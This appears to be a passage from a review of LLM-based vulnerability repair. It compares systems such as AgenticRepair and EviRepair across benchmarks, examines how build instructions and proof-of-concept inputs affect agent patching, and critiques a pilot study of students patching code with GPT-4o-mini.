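But the size of this drop depends heavily on the scoring. AgenticRepair's main results use a "strict" mode, in which the program must finish running the PoC without reporting any error, so correct patches that reject the malicious input with an error also fail. In the "generous" mode, which requires only that the PoC causes no sanitizer error or timeout, the full system fixed 160 flaws and the single agent fixed 112, a gap of 48 compared with 89 in strict mode.

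Although the history agent can search old commits, copying the official fix is unlikely to explain the results. The agent searches only commits made before the vulnerable version, none of the 298 patches was identical to the official one, and the changed lines overlapped by only 12% on average.

EviRepair puts more emphasis on checking what its agents find. One agent traces how an attacker's input reaches the dangerous code, a second writes a program that reproduces the flaw, and a third works out which inputs the patch must block and which it must still allow. A reviewer then reruns the reproduction and sends back any claim without evidence, even if the agents agree on it. After an agent writes the patch, another reviewer compares it with the diagnosis without seeing that agent's reasoning.

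Shi and colleagues compared EviRepair with Codex and OpenCode, giving each the same three models and a total of five hours per task.

| Benchmark and model | Codex | OpenCode | EviRepair |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchEval, DeepSeek-4.1-Flash | 78.3% | 87.8% | 89.1% |
| PatchEval, GLM-5.2 | 67.4% | 60.9% | 73.0% |
| PatchEval, Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 67.0% | 75.2% |
| SEC-bench, DeepSeek-4.1-Flash | 73.0% | 90.0% | 96.3% |
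| SEC-bench, GLM-5.2 | 62.0% | 77.3% | 94.0% |
| SEC-bench, Qwen3.8-27B | 52.7% | 82.7% | 89.0% |

EviRepair came first in all six comparisons. Shi and colleagues report average improvements of 16.37% on PatchEval and 40.33% on SEC-bench, but these are twice its actual average leads because they are the sums of its leads over Codex and OpenCode. On PatchEval, the leads are 9.13 and 7.24 points, which add up to 16.37 and average 8.2. The average on SEC-bench is 20.2 points.

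With DeepSeek-4.1-Flash on PatchEval, EviRepair fixed only three more vulnerabilities than OpenCode. Its lead over the better of the two plain agents was larger with the other two models, at 5.7 points with GLM-5.2 and 8.3 with Qwen3.8-27B. This looks like the opposite of AgenticRepair's results, where the strongest model gained most. Perhaps a very weak model can't use the extra evidence and a very strong one can find most of it without help, but this is only a guess because the two studies used different models and tools.

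EviRepair helped most with authorisation flaws, where the patch has to separate permitted requests from forbidden ones. It gave no advantage on flaws that trick a server into contacting another address. Shi and colleagues note that the agents couldn't properly reproduce such an attack because they had no network access.

The researchers also replaced the groups of agents with single agents, using GLM-5.2 on PatchEval's 230 tasks.

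| Version | Fixed |
|---|---|
| Full EviRepair | 168 (73.0%) |
| Single agent for diagnosis | 159 (69.1%) |
| Single agent for patching | 156 (67.8%) |
| Single agent for everything | 140 (60.9%) |

Replacing both groups reduced the number of fixes by 28, seven more than the combined loss from replacing each group separately. Shi and colleagues take this as a sign that the two stages catch each other's mistakes, but a difference of seven could easily be due to chance.

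The last row matches OpenCode's published score with the same model in all three programming languages, so it is probably the same experiment. Codex, also a single agent, fixed 67.4%. EviRepair's design therefore adds 12.2 points over one plain agent and 5.7 over the other. Some other specialised systems do worse than a good general agent, so the choice of baseline matters for them too.

EviRepair's SEC-bench scores use a "medium" mode, which accepts an error exit if the benchmark expects one, so they can't be compared directly with AgenticRepair's 73%. In this mode, AgenticRepair fixed 80.0% of the CVE tasks and EviRepair fixed between 90.0% and 95.5%, but with different models.

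### Build instructions, PoCs and hints

Extra information in the prompt can help an agent as much as a tool can. Le and colleagues tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.0 in OpenCode, first with each project's build and test commands and then without them.

| Language | PoC passes, without and with instructions | Developer's test passes, without and with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| C/C++ (25 flaws) | 72.0%, 92.0% | 28.0%, 36.0% |
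| Go (62 flaws) | 72.6%, 69.4% | 40.3%, 41.9% |
| Rust (25 flaws) | 80.0%, 84.0% | 56.0%, 56.0% |

The instructions appear to help most in C and C++, where almost every project has its own way of building, while Go and Rust have standard commands that an agent can guess. This explanation is plausible because an agent that can't build the project can't test its patch. But the 20-point gain in C/C++ amounts to only five flaws. Even if the instructions never turned a success into a failure, a split of 5 to 0 gives p = 0.06. The gain on the developer's tests is just two flaws.

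In a second experiment, Le and colleagues gave the agent the PoC. For Go, this was a short, readable program that calls the vulnerable function. The share of patches that stopped the PoC rose from 69.4% (43 flaws) to 95.2% (59 flaws), an increase far too large to be chance. The share that passed the developer's test rose much less, from 41.9% to 48.4%.

A readable PoC shows the agent which function fails and what input causes it to fail. It is also the test that determines the PoC score, which probably explains part of the difference between the two gains.

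For C/C++, adding the PoC, usually a binary file, changed neither rate. Le and colleagues explain that such a file gives a model very little information, especially when the bug description already includes the sanitizer's call stack. However, the agent was already stopping the PoC for 23 of the 25 flaws (92%), so even a very useful PoC could hardly have raised that rate. The developer's-test rate had more room to rise but stayed at 36%.

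Hints don't always help. On VulnRepairEval, the benchmark of 23 Python flaws, Wang and colleagues found that hints made little difference to the 2025 models. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4 increasing amounts of information about the libtiff flaw CVE-2016-5321. With the error message, it explained the flaw correctly. With the type of flaw and the PoC as well, it also proposed the right kind of fix. But it never wrote a correct patch, even with all the information the researchers had. This is a single case with an old model, but it shows that a model may use hints to explain a flaw correctly and still be unable to write a working patch.

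Le and colleagues recommend that benchmarks publish scores both with and without any PoC or build scripts they supply, to separate an agent's skill from the help it receives.

### People patching with a language model

A person can also do the repair, with the model as the assisting tool. In *Helpful or Harmful?*, Biolo, Tezza and colleagues (2026) ran a pilot with eight PhD students who had basic to intermediate experience with Python. Each student repaired two flaws with GPT-4o-mini and two without it, and different students repaired each flaw under the two conditions. They could search the web in both conditions and had 20 minutes per flaw.

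The students could run a set of visible tests as often as they liked. After they submitted a patch, hidden tests checked for other ways to exploit the flaw. The researchers expected the model to save time but to produce more "fake fixes", patches that pass the functional tests but fail a security test.

| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time | 15.59 minutes | 13.82 minutes |
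| Median time | 18.00 minutes | 13.98 minutes |
| Passed the functional tests | 9 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Passed all security tests | 7 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Fake fixes | 2 | 0 |

The students were slightly faster with the model, and the only two fake fixes came from students working without it. Neither result means much with 16 submissions per condition from eight people. One more secure patch would have made the security results equal, and the difference in fake fixes isn't statistically significant. The 20-minute limit also affects the times, because students who ran out might have needed much longer. Several said that 20 minutes was often too short without the model.

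GPT-4o-mini is also an old and small model, and the students used it through a chat window. An agent that can edit the code and run the tests might change the results considerably. The pilot mainly tested the experiment's design. For the main study, Biolo and colleagues plan to recruit 60 freelance developers, offer a choice of three models and extend the time limit to 30 minutes.
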